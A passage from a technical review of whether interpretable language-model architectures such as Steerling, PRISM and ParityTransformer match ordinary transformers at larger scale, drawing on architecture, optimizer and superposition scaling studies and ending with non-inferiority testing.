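### Four measures of interpretability

Madsen and colleagues' most surprising claim is that interpretability improves with scale. They tracked two losses that should be low, concept loss and independence loss, and two measures that should be high, concept contribution and alignment. Concept contribution is the share of a token's logit that comes from named and learned concepts, ignoring signs. Alignment is a language model's 1-to-5 rating of how well a concept's name matches the tokens it makes more likely.

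They forecast Steerling's values in two ways, once from compute alone and once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

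All four measures improved with compute in the small models of both families. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate, while more training text mainly improved alignment. In the small models, the second forecast explains 62–94% of the variation in the measures, compared with 49–75% for the forecast based on compute alone.

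Guide Labs reports that the independence loss came out better than predicted, but this is true only of the forecast from compute. The measured loss was about 2.5 times the better-fitting forecast of 0.624, probably because of the late entanglement. Even a good scaling law for interpretability can't predict a training problem that never occurred in the small models.

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If about eight concepts apply to each passage, as in Atlas's own tests, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs reports a better measure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative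 one. Ismail and colleagues had found that this kind of accuracy was flat across model sizes, so the evidence that detection improves with scale is mixed.

Concept contribution has two weaknesses. It includes the learned concepts, whose meanings people have to work out afterwards, so the named library accounts for only part of the 87.6%. It also measures the size of the contributions rather than their effect on the prediction. If one part of the hidden state added 5 to the score of every token, it would raise the measure without changing any probability, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Removing the residual is a more direct test. When Guide Labs removed it from the finished model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly, which is encouraging. Measuring the loss without the residual would be more informative, since PRISM's small residual turned out to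 matter a good deal for predicting text.

None of the four measures tests directly for leakage. A concept could activate on the right passages and favor the right tokens while its exact activation strength also encoded other information, as happened in the image models. The independence loss detects only linear correlation between the named and learned parts.

The measures also don't show how the model arrived at its concepts. Steerling computes the concepts after 32 ordinary transformer layers, so it has the same limitation as PRISM, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The library isn't well suited to safety monitoring yet, since only eight of its labels concern alignment.

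### Tests from outside the company

Barbiero and colleagues ran the most substantial outside tests. The tests are not fully independent, because Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper.

Barbiero and colleagues tested Steerling itself. They calculated how small changes in the input would change the final hidden state, and how much of that change the most active named concepts could account for. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the library, accounted for nearly all of it. They conclude that Steerling's predictions depend on its named concepts.

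That conclusion may be too strong. The module computes every concept's activation from the hidden state, so a few hundred different activations might account for most of the changes in that state even if the concepts were mislabeled. Barbiero and colleagues also point out that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions got worse.

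The other test compared small models trained from scratch on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a GPT-2-style transformer. Unlike the 8-billion-parameter results, this comparison includes an ordinary model.

A strict bottleneck, using only named concepts, had more than ten times the ordinary model's perplexity, a gap in loss of over 2.3 nats. Named concepts alone are therefore not enough to predict even simple text. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and a Steerling-like model came within what Barbiero and colleagues call "a small factor" of the ordinary model's perplexity. They say in their abstract that their own design matches ordinary models, but a small factor in perplexity can be a large gap in loss, since even a factor of 1.5 would be 0.41 nats.

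Their design had the lowest perplexity of the interpretable models. It trains the concept part on its own and keeps the residual from influencing it, so the concept part has to capture as much as it can. With the residual switched off, the model's perplexity was about as bad as the strict bottleneck's, so most of its fluency still came from the residual, which people can't read.

Barbiero and colleagues also measured how much changing a concept altered each model's next-token probabilities, and found the weakest effect in the Steerling-like model. The comparison is a little unfair, because they changed the concepts' activations directly in the other models but added concept directions to the early layers in the Steerling-like one, as Guide Labs does for steering. In a second test, they suppressed or promoted whole groups of related concepts and looked at the effect on the words associated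 with them. The Steerling-like model had the sharpest response in this test, and suppressing a group nearly eliminated its words.

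## How other architectures and training methods fared when small-scale results were scaled up

Without a conventional model matched to Steerling for comparison, anyone judging its design has to extrapolate from smaller models. Researchers have often extrapolated in the same way about changes unrelated to interpretability, and some of those changes have since been tested at large scale.

### Published improvements that didn't transfer

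In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase. They compared each with a 223-million-parameter transformer, using the same training settings and, in most cases, about the same number of parameters or operations. Most modifications made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as a different activation function, or designs that had more parameters or ran more slowly. Other helpful modifications, including the mixture of experts, had been developed in that same codebase.

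Faulty reimplementation could explain some of the failures, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed the versions were correct. The fixed settings are a more serious concern, because a modification may need its own learning rate to work well.

The models in that study are tiny by current standards. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the comparison with 19 modifications, most of them newer, in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Every run used the same 23 billion tokens and almost exactly the same compute. To measure chance variation, they trained the baseline with three random seeds. Its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

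Only two modifications clearly beat the baseline after correcting for the number tested, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. The second, HybridNorm, became unstable at 3 billion parameters and failed to finish training with any of three seeds. The modifications that finished training at that size still helped or hurt as they had at smaller scale, but the ranking of the promising ones changed.

An interpretable design only has to match the baseline, and by that standard the record is much better. At 1.2 billion parameters, 13 of the 19 modifications scored above the baseline or within noise of it. But these modifications were designed to improve performance, so constraints designed for interpretability will probably do worse.

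Some of the failures were hard to detect from the loss. Sigmoid attention scores each earlier token separately, whereas ordinary attention uses a softmax, so raising one token's weight lowers the others'. Sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average score was 16 points lower. Another change to attention raised the loss more, by 3.0%, but lowered the score by only 6 points. Zhao and colleagues found this mismatch mainly in designs that change attention's output, so it isn't a reason to distrust loss in general.

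### Ten architectures from 15 million to 40 billion parameters

Comparing architectures at one model size can't show whether the gap between them will grow at larger sizes. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models of ten architectures at up to five sizes. They trained every model for the same number of steps on the same web text, then fine-tuned it on language tests.

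The table shows the loss of six of the designs minus that of the ordinary transformer at the same nominal size, so a negative number means the design did better. The last column gives the difference in score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, at the design's largest size.

| Design | 16M | 60M | 223M | 738M | 2.9B | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Softmaxes | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
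| Evolved Transformer | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.06 | −3.2 |
| Funnel Transformer | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.12 | −13.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −22.6 |
| Lightweight convolution | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.26 | −17.4 |
| Performer | +0.41 | +0.42 | +0.48 | +0.55 | – | −25.9 |

The column headings give the ordinary transformer's parameter counts. The other designs differ somewhat in parameters and compute. The largest Mixture of Softmaxes, for example, used about 75% more operations than the largest transformer, so its lower loss isn't a gain in efficiency.

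Lightweight convolution gives the most reason to worry about claims of parity based on small models. It replaces attention with a step that combines nearby tokens, and at the smallest size its loss was 0.03 nats higher than the transformer's. At the largest size the gap was 0.26 nats, or about 30% in perplexity, even though the convolutional model used about 20% more operations. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, was slightly better than the transformer on both loss and SuperGLUE at the smallest size but worse on both at the largest.

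Performer approximates attention so that its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It was already far behind at small scale, so a small test was enough to reveal a problem. It fell further behind as it grew, and its SuperGLUE score dropped by a point between its two largest versions.

Loss was a much poorer guide to SuperGLUE scores for MLP-Mixer and the Funnel Transformer. MLP-Mixer uses learned mixing across positions instead of attention when it reads the input, and Funnel shortens the input as it passes through the layers. Three models reached the same loss of 1.61 nats, but the second-largest ordinary transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, the largest Funnel 68.0 and the largest MLP-Mixer 58.9. The two designs' gaps in nats stayed roughly constant, so the penalty might have looked small and fixed from loss alone. Tay and colleagues suggest that some designs, such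 as convolutions, lack a way to compare different parts of the input, which many SuperGLUE questions require.

Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute (a slope of 0.54), while the Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, had a slope of only 0.23. Mixtures of experts have since become common at frontier scale, although that slope alone would have made the Switch Transformer look like a poor candidate for large models. Tay and colleagues warned at the time that they had scaled the largest Switch model poorly. A low slope can therefore result from how researchers enlarge a design as well as from the design itself.

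### Optimizers whose advantage shrank

An optimizer is the rule for updating a model's weights at each training step. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, but many papers have reported alternatives that are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, Stanford, 2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

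The researchers tuned each optimizer with unusual care, changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped, until nothing improved the loss noticeably. They did this for six combinations of model size and training length, then retuned the most sensitive settings on larger runs and fitted a formula to predict good settings at 1.2 billion parameters. They measured each optimizer's speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

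Much of the reported advantage of alternative optimizers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings based on GPT-3's. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the alternatives. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

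The remaining advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew. Muon, one of the best alternatives, adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix at once, while AdamW scales the update to each weight separately. Muon was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, its average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's (66.98% against 67.15%). A scaling law that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

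Developers have since used Muon at far larger sizes. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model trained with a variant of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon. Adoption by several leading developers makes it unlikely that Muon is much worse than AdamW at scale, though it doesn't show how much better it is.

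Newer comparisons still disagree. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes these optimizers' steady gains to a better way of carrying settings from small models to large ones. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) estimates that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison with equal data. AdamW won on language models when the two were compared by training time, because the standard Muon code spent more than half of that time on the optimizer's own calculations.

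Muon's advantage may therefore have shrunk in the Stanford tests partly because of the settings used. But if a careful study can get the trend wrong for an optimizer that many groups use, a forecast for an interpretable design that one company has scaled once is even less certain.

### Advances that are worth more at scale

The LSTM's disadvantage relative to the transformer grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM's compute multiplier rose from 7.9 to 29 within their small experiments. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about the level that the compute trend for notable models had reached by 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of about 350 at that scale. Most other changes, such as better activation functions and normalization, were worth less than a factor of 2 each.

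They estimate all progress between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. The exact figures are uncertain because the experiments were very small and the result is sensitive to the LSTM's fitted exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent much less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for transformers.

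The gains also overlapped when the changes were combined. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage. The penalties from interpretability constraints might combine just as unpredictably, so a constraint that does little harm in a plain GPT-2-style model could do more or less harm in a modern recipe with many other changes.

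### Linear attention, a change that held up

Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Linear attention replaces this record with a fixed-size memory. Performer, an early version, had discouraging results in 2022. Some of the largest models now use newer versions, usually in hybrids that keep ordinary attention in some layers.

Gated DeltaNet, a popular recent version, updates its memory after each token. In the variant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used, the calculation is

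```
S_new = a * S_old * (I - 2b * k k') + v k'
y     = S_new * q
```

S is the memory, a table of numbers, and I is the identity matrix. The key k acts as the address for storing the content v. The numbers a and b are both between 0 and 1; a makes old content fade, and b controls how the layer changes what it had already stored at that address. At b = 0.5 the old content at the address disappears, and above that its sign flips, which helps the layer track things that switch back and forth. The layer then uses the query q to read from the memory. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, such a layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, compared with 512 MiB for a full-attention layer of similar shape.

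*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public test. The researchers first fitted scaling laws to models of up to about a billion parameters, comparing an ordinary transformer, pure Gated DeltaNet, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 5.5 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a very similar transformer that Ai2 had already trained.

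The scaling law predicted a loss of 2.142 nats for the hybrid, very close to the measured 2.136. Olmo 3's loss was 2.17. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer.

Even so, the small runs could not establish which design would perform better. At 10^22 FLOPs, the fitted curves put the hybrid about 0.04 nats ahead, but the 95% interval ran from 0.14 nats ahead to 0.06 behind. An accurate forecast for one model can leave the difference between two models uncertain. When Merrill and colleagues assumed that both designs had the same exponents, they found that the hybrid learned significantly more from the same amount of data.

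After the main stage of training, the hybrid led on math and multiple-choice benchmarks but was 2.5 points behind on code and 2.3 points behind on general question answering. After a second stage, it led in all four areas.

Other developers tested hybrids in different ways:

- *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The type of linear attention that did best alone was not reliably the best in a hybrid.
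- *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling curves for several ratios of linear to full attention before choosing one for its models.
- Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, compared a hybrid with full attention at 48 billion total parameters, using an identical training recipe. The hybrid did better on all the tasks they tested.

The team behind Kimi Linear then used the design in Kimi K3, a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (*Kimi K3*, 2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers, arranged in the same pattern as in the 48-billion-parameter model. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear.

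K3 shows that a hybrid can work at close to the largest scale. Its reported 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 comes from all the changes together, including the training data, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the hybrid design. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 still trailed the strongest proprietary models at its release in July 2026.

K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which vary how much each layer takes from earlier layers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they lowered the average score by 6 points and raised the loss by 13%. The poor results may have come from the version tested or from settings chosen for a different design. Small tests can therefore underestimate a method as well as overestimate it.

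### Replacing attention or adding a module

This record is a reason for caution about interpretable designs that change how a transformer computes. Tay and colleagues advised against staking an expensive run on a design that drastically changes attention. ProtoT makes such a change, and its gap already widens with longer texts. A near-tie at a few million parameters would not be very reassuring, since lightweight convolution had one too.

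The hybrids avoided the weaknesses of pure linear attention by keeping full attention in about a quarter of their layers, and an interpretable model could similarly leave some layers unconstrained. A few full-attention layers do little harm in a hybrid, which only has to save memory and compute. But in an interpretable model, important reasoning could move into the unconstrained layers, where people can't read it.

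PRISM's prototypes and Steerling's concept module come after the last layer and leave attention and the MLPs unchanged, and their residuals carry whatever the readable parts miss. The failures of Performer and convolutions, which restrict how information moves between tokens, are therefore a poor guide to how these designs scale. The closest match in Tay and colleagues' table is Mixture of Softmaxes, which also changes only the output. Its effect on loss stayed at 0.04 or 0.05 nats from 60 million to 2.9 billion parameters. This is only weak evidence that the penalty from prototypes and concepts would stay constant, because they constrain what the transformer learns, whereas Mixture of Softmaxes made the output layer more flexible.

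The optimizer studies may be more relevant, because these modules affect performance mainly through training. Each adds several losses that have to be weighted. Settings that work in a small model may be wrong for a large one, as Steerling's masking schedule was, and better settings might remove part of the penalty. The penalty can therefore be hard to predict from small runs even when a module leaves the transformer's architecture intact.

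## Whether the gap shrinks or grows, compared across the cases

Researchers have tested interpretable language models against baselines too different for the results to be plotted on one curve, but a side-by-side comparison can still suggest which constraints come with small performance gaps. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes one more design to include, ParityTransformer, which passes the input of every MLP through a sparse code.

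The last column of the table shows whether information can bypass the readable part.

| Design | Where the constraint sits | Largest model compared | Gap, smallest to largest | Matched on | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with normalization | Every MLP | 50 billion parameters | Mostly within 0.01 nats at every size | Size, training text | Probably, through the normalization |
| CRATE | Every MLP | 81 million | 0.23 to 0.35 nats over the three smallest sizes | Layers, tokens | No |
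| Weight-sparse | Nearly all weights | About 1 billion, mostly zeros | 100 to 1,000 times the compute (one overall estimate) | Capability | Only a table of token pairs |
| ParityTransformer | Input to every MLP | 1.3 billion | 9.4 to 6.7 times the text | Loss, architecture | Attention and skip connections |
| Monet | Every MLP | 4.1 billion | 0.7 to 1.7 points with examples, 1.0 to 0.9 without | Approximate size, tokens | No |
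| MoE-X | Every MLP | 555 million active | 0.06 nats, then mixed results | Active and total size | No |
| EMO | Choice of experts | 1 billion active, 14 billion total | 0.7 to 1.0 points with more training (one size) | Size, tokens | The experts are ordinary MLPs |
| Dual-stream, Kronecker mixing | Attention, residual stream | 29 million | 0.06 to about 0.15 nats, depending on the baseline (one size) | Width | Dense MLPs |
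| PRISM | Output | 1.6 billion | 0.09 to 0.05 nats on FineWeb; 0.14 on Nemotron (one size) | Size, tokens | Yes |
| ProtoT | Every attention step | About 50 million | 0.140 to 0.134 nats | Width, layers | Only for a token's own information |
| Steerling's design | Output | About 5 billion | Plotted only | Approximate compute | Yes |

### The distance to frontier scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Unpublished runs may be larger. A LessWrong discussion, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, includes an informal estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs for a 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5.

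The next table shows how far the main tests are from Grok 4 in training compute. All the figures except the two for Steerling are estimates from the 6PD rule. The SoLU estimate also assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, as for Chinchilla.

| Test | Training compute in FLOPs | Orders of magnitude below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU, 50 billion parameters | About 3 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| Steerling-8B, without a dense counterpart | 7.6 × 10^22 | 3.8 |
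| EMO | 6 × 10^21 | 4.9 |
| Monet | 2.5 × 10^21 | 5.3 |
| Largest budget in Steerling's sweep | 3.1 × 10^20 | 6.2 |
| ParityTransformer | 1.6 × 10^20 | 6.5 |
| PRISM, matched comparison | 9 × 10^19 | 6.7 |
| CRATE | About 6 × 10^19 | 6.9 |
| ProtoT | Under 10^18 | More than 8.7 |

Except for SoLU's, every comparison with a proper baseline stops about five or more orders of magnitude short of frontier scale. Marin's accurate forecast covered only 2.5 orders of magnitude. Over such distances, a small difference in slope matters. For example, an interpretable model might match the dense one at the end of Steerling's sweep, but its reducible loss might then fall with an exponent of 0.145 instead of 0.15. At the scale of Grok 4, it would need about 1.6 times the dense model's compute to reach the same loss.

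The distance between the scale at which these designs are tested and the frontier is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a design whose tests stay the same size falls another 0.7 orders of magnitude behind each year.

### Trends within each design

The gap seems to shrink with size for PRISM, MoE-X, Steerling's design and ParityTransformer, but none of these trends is reliable. PRISM's settings changed along with its size, MoE-X has results at only two sizes, and Steerling's concept library put the smallest models at a disadvantage. ParityTransformer has a problem with its baseline, explained below.

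The evidence that gaps grow is not much better. CRATE's comes from three tiny models with fewer parameters than their baselines, PRISM's comes from the three FineWeb models that shared settings, and Monet's comes only from prompts with worked examples.

ProtoT's gap in nats barely changed, but it was measured at only two model sizes. SoLU with normalization is the only case where the gap stayed flat over a long range of sizes, but its constraint may have been partly undone.

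### A sparse code before every MLP

ParityTransformer is an important test because it constrains every layer, yet needs far less than 100 times the compute of a dense model. Before each MLP, it does the following:

1. It scores a first group of features against the token's list of numbers and keeps the strongest matches, positive or negative.
2. It scores only the features linked to those matches in a fixed hierarchy, and again keeps the strongest. Some versions repeat this step.
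3. It adds up the directions of the features it kept, each weighted by its score, and passes only the rescaled sum to the MLP.

Storing a separate learned direction for every feature would add many parameters and slow training. In a test with 205-million-parameter models, an ordinary sparse bottleneck increased the parameter count to 1.0 billion and made training 4.6 times slower than for the dense model.

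ParityTransformer calculates its directions instead. The first few each pick out a single number in the list, and the rest are patterns of plus and minus signs. To find each sign, the software takes the feature's index in binary, counts the ones among certain digits, and checks whether the count is even or odd. With a width of d, this method can produce about d² directions, and the cosine between any two is at most 2/√d + 1/d in magnitude. At the larger model's width of 2,048, that allows about 4.2 million directions with cosines of at most 0.045 in magnitude.

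Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformers on 20 billion tokens, then found how much text a dense model of the same size needed to reach nearly the same loss.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ParityTransformer's loss after 20 billion tokens | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Dense model's loss | 3.135 | 2.828 |
| Dense model's training tokens | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
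| Ratio of training text | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of training time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Product of the two ratios | About 14 | About 8 |

The product seems to fall with size, but the larger dense model was a weak baseline. It was trained on only 2.3 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 for the smaller one. By the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a dense model with fewer parameters and more training text could have reached the same loss with about 40% less compute. Against that baseline, the larger ParityTransformer would need about 13 times the compute, close to the smaller ParityTransformer's 14. This correction is rough because the formula comes from different models and data, but it is large enough to remove most of the apparent trend.

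In return, every feature that an MLP uses has to appear in the sparse code. Mack and colleagues edited features to change a model's answer on three known tasks, and needed fewer edits with ParityTransformer than with a dense model and a sparse autoencoder. But automated descriptions of ParityTransformer's features were less accurate, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

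Attention remains unconstrained. Early experiments with the bottleneck before attention reached a similar loss but made the model less interpretable.

### What a bypass contributes

Some of the smallest gaps are in designs that add a readable part at the output or leave a bypass. The largest is in weight-sparse models, where the constraint applies to almost the whole computation. The designs differ in too many other ways for the table alone to show why their gaps differ. Tests that changed only a small part of the model are more convincing. SoLU did clearly worse without its normalization, and both the test models for Steerling and Barbiero and colleagues' story models did clearly worse without a residual.

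PRISM is an exception to the pattern. It has a residual bypass and constrains only the output, but its gap on Nemotron was 0.14 nats, as large as ProtoT's, even though ProtoT replaces attention in every layer. ProtoT's models were much smaller, and its gap grew on longer texts, so the two designs may not be equally good. But a bypass doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the extra training losses can still interfere with learning to predict text.

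EMO is an exception in the other direction. No route through the model bypasses the choice of experts, yet it came within about a point of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Its constraint is mild because it limits only which experts a token can use, not what those experts compute.

How much information a constraint removes probably matters more than which layer it applies to. ParityTransformer's MLPs don't receive information that its sparse code leaves out, but attention can still read the whole residual stream. Weight-sparse models lose nearly all their connections in every layer, so they have fewer ways to compensate.

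Designs with small gaps also tend to explain less of the model. PRISM and Steerling leave all the layers before the output unexplained, while people can follow some weight-sparse circuits from the input to the prediction. Near-parity for PRISM or Steerling is therefore evidence that making the last step readable reduces performance only slightly, but it provides little evidence about the effect of making the earlier layers readable too.

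### Why losing superposition could hurt more at scale

There is a theoretical reason to expect some constraints to become more harmful as models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a toy model that compresses n features into a list of m numbers and then tries to recover them:

```
h = W'x
y = ReLU(W*h + b)
loss = average of |y - x|^2
```

Here x holds the strength of every feature, and most of its entries are zero. Each row of the matrix W is one feature's direction in the compressed list h. W' is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of learned offsets, and y is the reconstruction. Some features are much more common than others.

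The researchers controlled superposition with a term that changes the length of W's rows during training. When the term shrank the rows, only the most common features kept a direction. When it pushed the row lengths toward 1, nearly all features kept a direction, and the directions overlapped.

With little superposition, most of the error comes from features the model doesn't represent. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss is lowest when the model stores only the m most common features, and it then falls as m^(1−α). With strong superposition, the error comes from overlaps between feature directions. The squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so the loss falls in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

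If α is 1.2, doubling the width of a model with strong superposition halves its loss, while a model without superposition must be 32 times as wide to achieve the same reduction, since 32^0.2 = 2. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew roughly as width to the power of 2.5. At that rate, halving the loss would take about 6 times as many parameters with superposition and about 6,000 times as many without it.

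Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and found that all four families used strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This supports the theory, though other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

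If an interpretable design prevented superposition, its reducible loss would therefore fall more slowly than a dense model's, and its compute multiplier would grow without limit. This argument depends on two premises, and neither holds for every design.

One premise of the theory is that the constraint prevents superposition. Steerling, PRISM and ParityTransformer only make superposition easier to read, so the theory gives no strong reason to expect their gaps to grow. Steerling has about 135,000 concept directions in a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, or about 33 per dimension, so the directions have to overlap. Madsen and colleagues describe its module as sidestepping superposition because each concept has its own direction, but this only means that people don't have to recover the directions after training. PRISM likewise has 16,384 prototypes in 1,600 dimensions, and ParityTransformer depends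 on a large set of overlapping directions.

SoLU is the best test among the designs that discourage superposition. Without normalization, its performance penalty was greater in larger models, as the theory predicts. Those results were preliminary, and part of the penalty may have come from an optimization problem, but no other case fits the theory as closely.

The other premise is that width limits performance. Liu and colleagues expect depth to matter more beyond about 70 billion parameters, because developers have enlarged models of that size mainly by adding layers. The toy model has no transformer layers, so it can't predict how a constraint on every layer would affect a very deep model.

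### Superposition saves neurons more than connections

Storing features is easier than computing with them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how large a network must be to compute many new features at once. In its main example, each new feature is the logical AND of two inputs, so it is active only if both inputs are. Only a few inputs are active at any time.

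They proved that a network computing F such features needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons and F log F parameters, if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. They also constructed a network that comes close to both limits. The table omits the constant factors from these lower bounds and uses base-2 logarithms, so only the trends are meaningful.

| Features | Neurons with one per feature | Neurons with superposition | Ratio | Parameters with superposition |
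|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 365 | 27 | 130,000 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 4,500 | 220 | 20 million |
| 100 million | 100 million | 52,000 | 1,900 | 2.7 billion |

As the number of features grows, a network with one neuron per feature needs an ever larger multiple of the neurons that a network using superposition needs. But each of its neurons needs only three connections, two for its inputs and one for its output. A million features would therefore take 3 million nonzero weights, which is no more than superposition requires. Superposition saves neurons but few useful connections.

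Most chips handle weights as full matrices. If a million neurons read from a million inputs, the matrix has a trillion entries, even if all but 2 million are zero. Weight-sparse models are in roughly this position, because their training code multiplies by the zeros. Gao and colleagues found that a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had both lower loss and smaller circuits. In principle, a network without superposition could need few connections at any scale, but on current hardware its extra width would take more and more computation as the network grew.

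The bounds describe the best possible network for a simple kind of logic, and trained networks may be far from it. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a trained toy model that doesn't approach the bounds, but that model was restricted only in its neurons and had plenty of parameters.

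Even weight-sparse models seem to keep some superposition. Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful, but that much wider models, with millions of dimensions instead of thousands, might not need it.

### Whether larger models have room to spare

The gap may shrink with scale because a constraint that leaves a small model short of capacity may leave a large one with enough. A module of fixed size, such as Steerling's, also takes up a smaller share of the parameters as the rest of the model grows.

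The number of directions a model can hold with little overlap can grow faster than its width. Liu and colleagues note that up to about m²/2 directions can have equally small overlaps in m dimensions. That is about 33,000 directions at a width of 256, far fewer than Steerling's 135,000 concepts, and 8.4 million at a width of 4,096. A concept library that causes little interference in a large model could therefore cause severe interference in the smallest models in a sweep.

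Madsen and colleagues' sweep is consistent with this. With ten times the compute, the best size for a next-token model grew 3.4-fold without concepts and 4.2-fold with them, which suggests that the interpretable models may gain more from extra parameters. But once the library fits, the gap would stop shrinking for this reason, and any penalty from the training losses would remain, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the steep early slope to frontier scale.

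PRISM's results suggest that crowding isn't the whole problem. Its smallest model had 8,192 prototypes at a width of 768, which has room for about 295,000 directions, but the gap grew over the next two sizes with the same settings.

The argument also assumes that the number of features people need to read grows more slowly than the available capacity. A fixed library meets this assumption because it doesn't grow, but a larger model may learn concepts that the library lacks. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who identified about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, which suggests spare capacity, but the number needed per token rose.

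By the m²/2 rule, a width of about 14,000 has room for 100 million features, so even that many would not rule out designs that allow overlapping directions. Giving each feature its own neuron would take 100 million neurons. If larger models do have room to spare, this helps designs that label overlapping directions much more than designs that try to eliminate the overlap.

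## What would count as adequate evidence of parity

A convincing test of parity could use models well below frontier scale. But its designers would have to compare models that differ only in the interpretability constraint, do so at several sizes, and state in advance how large a performance gap they would accept.

### Non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new drug is safer than the standard one and only has to work about as well. No trial can prove that two drugs are equally effective, so the researchers choose a margin beforehand, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept. After the trial, they calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference. They call the new drug non-inferior only if the worst value in that range is within the margin.

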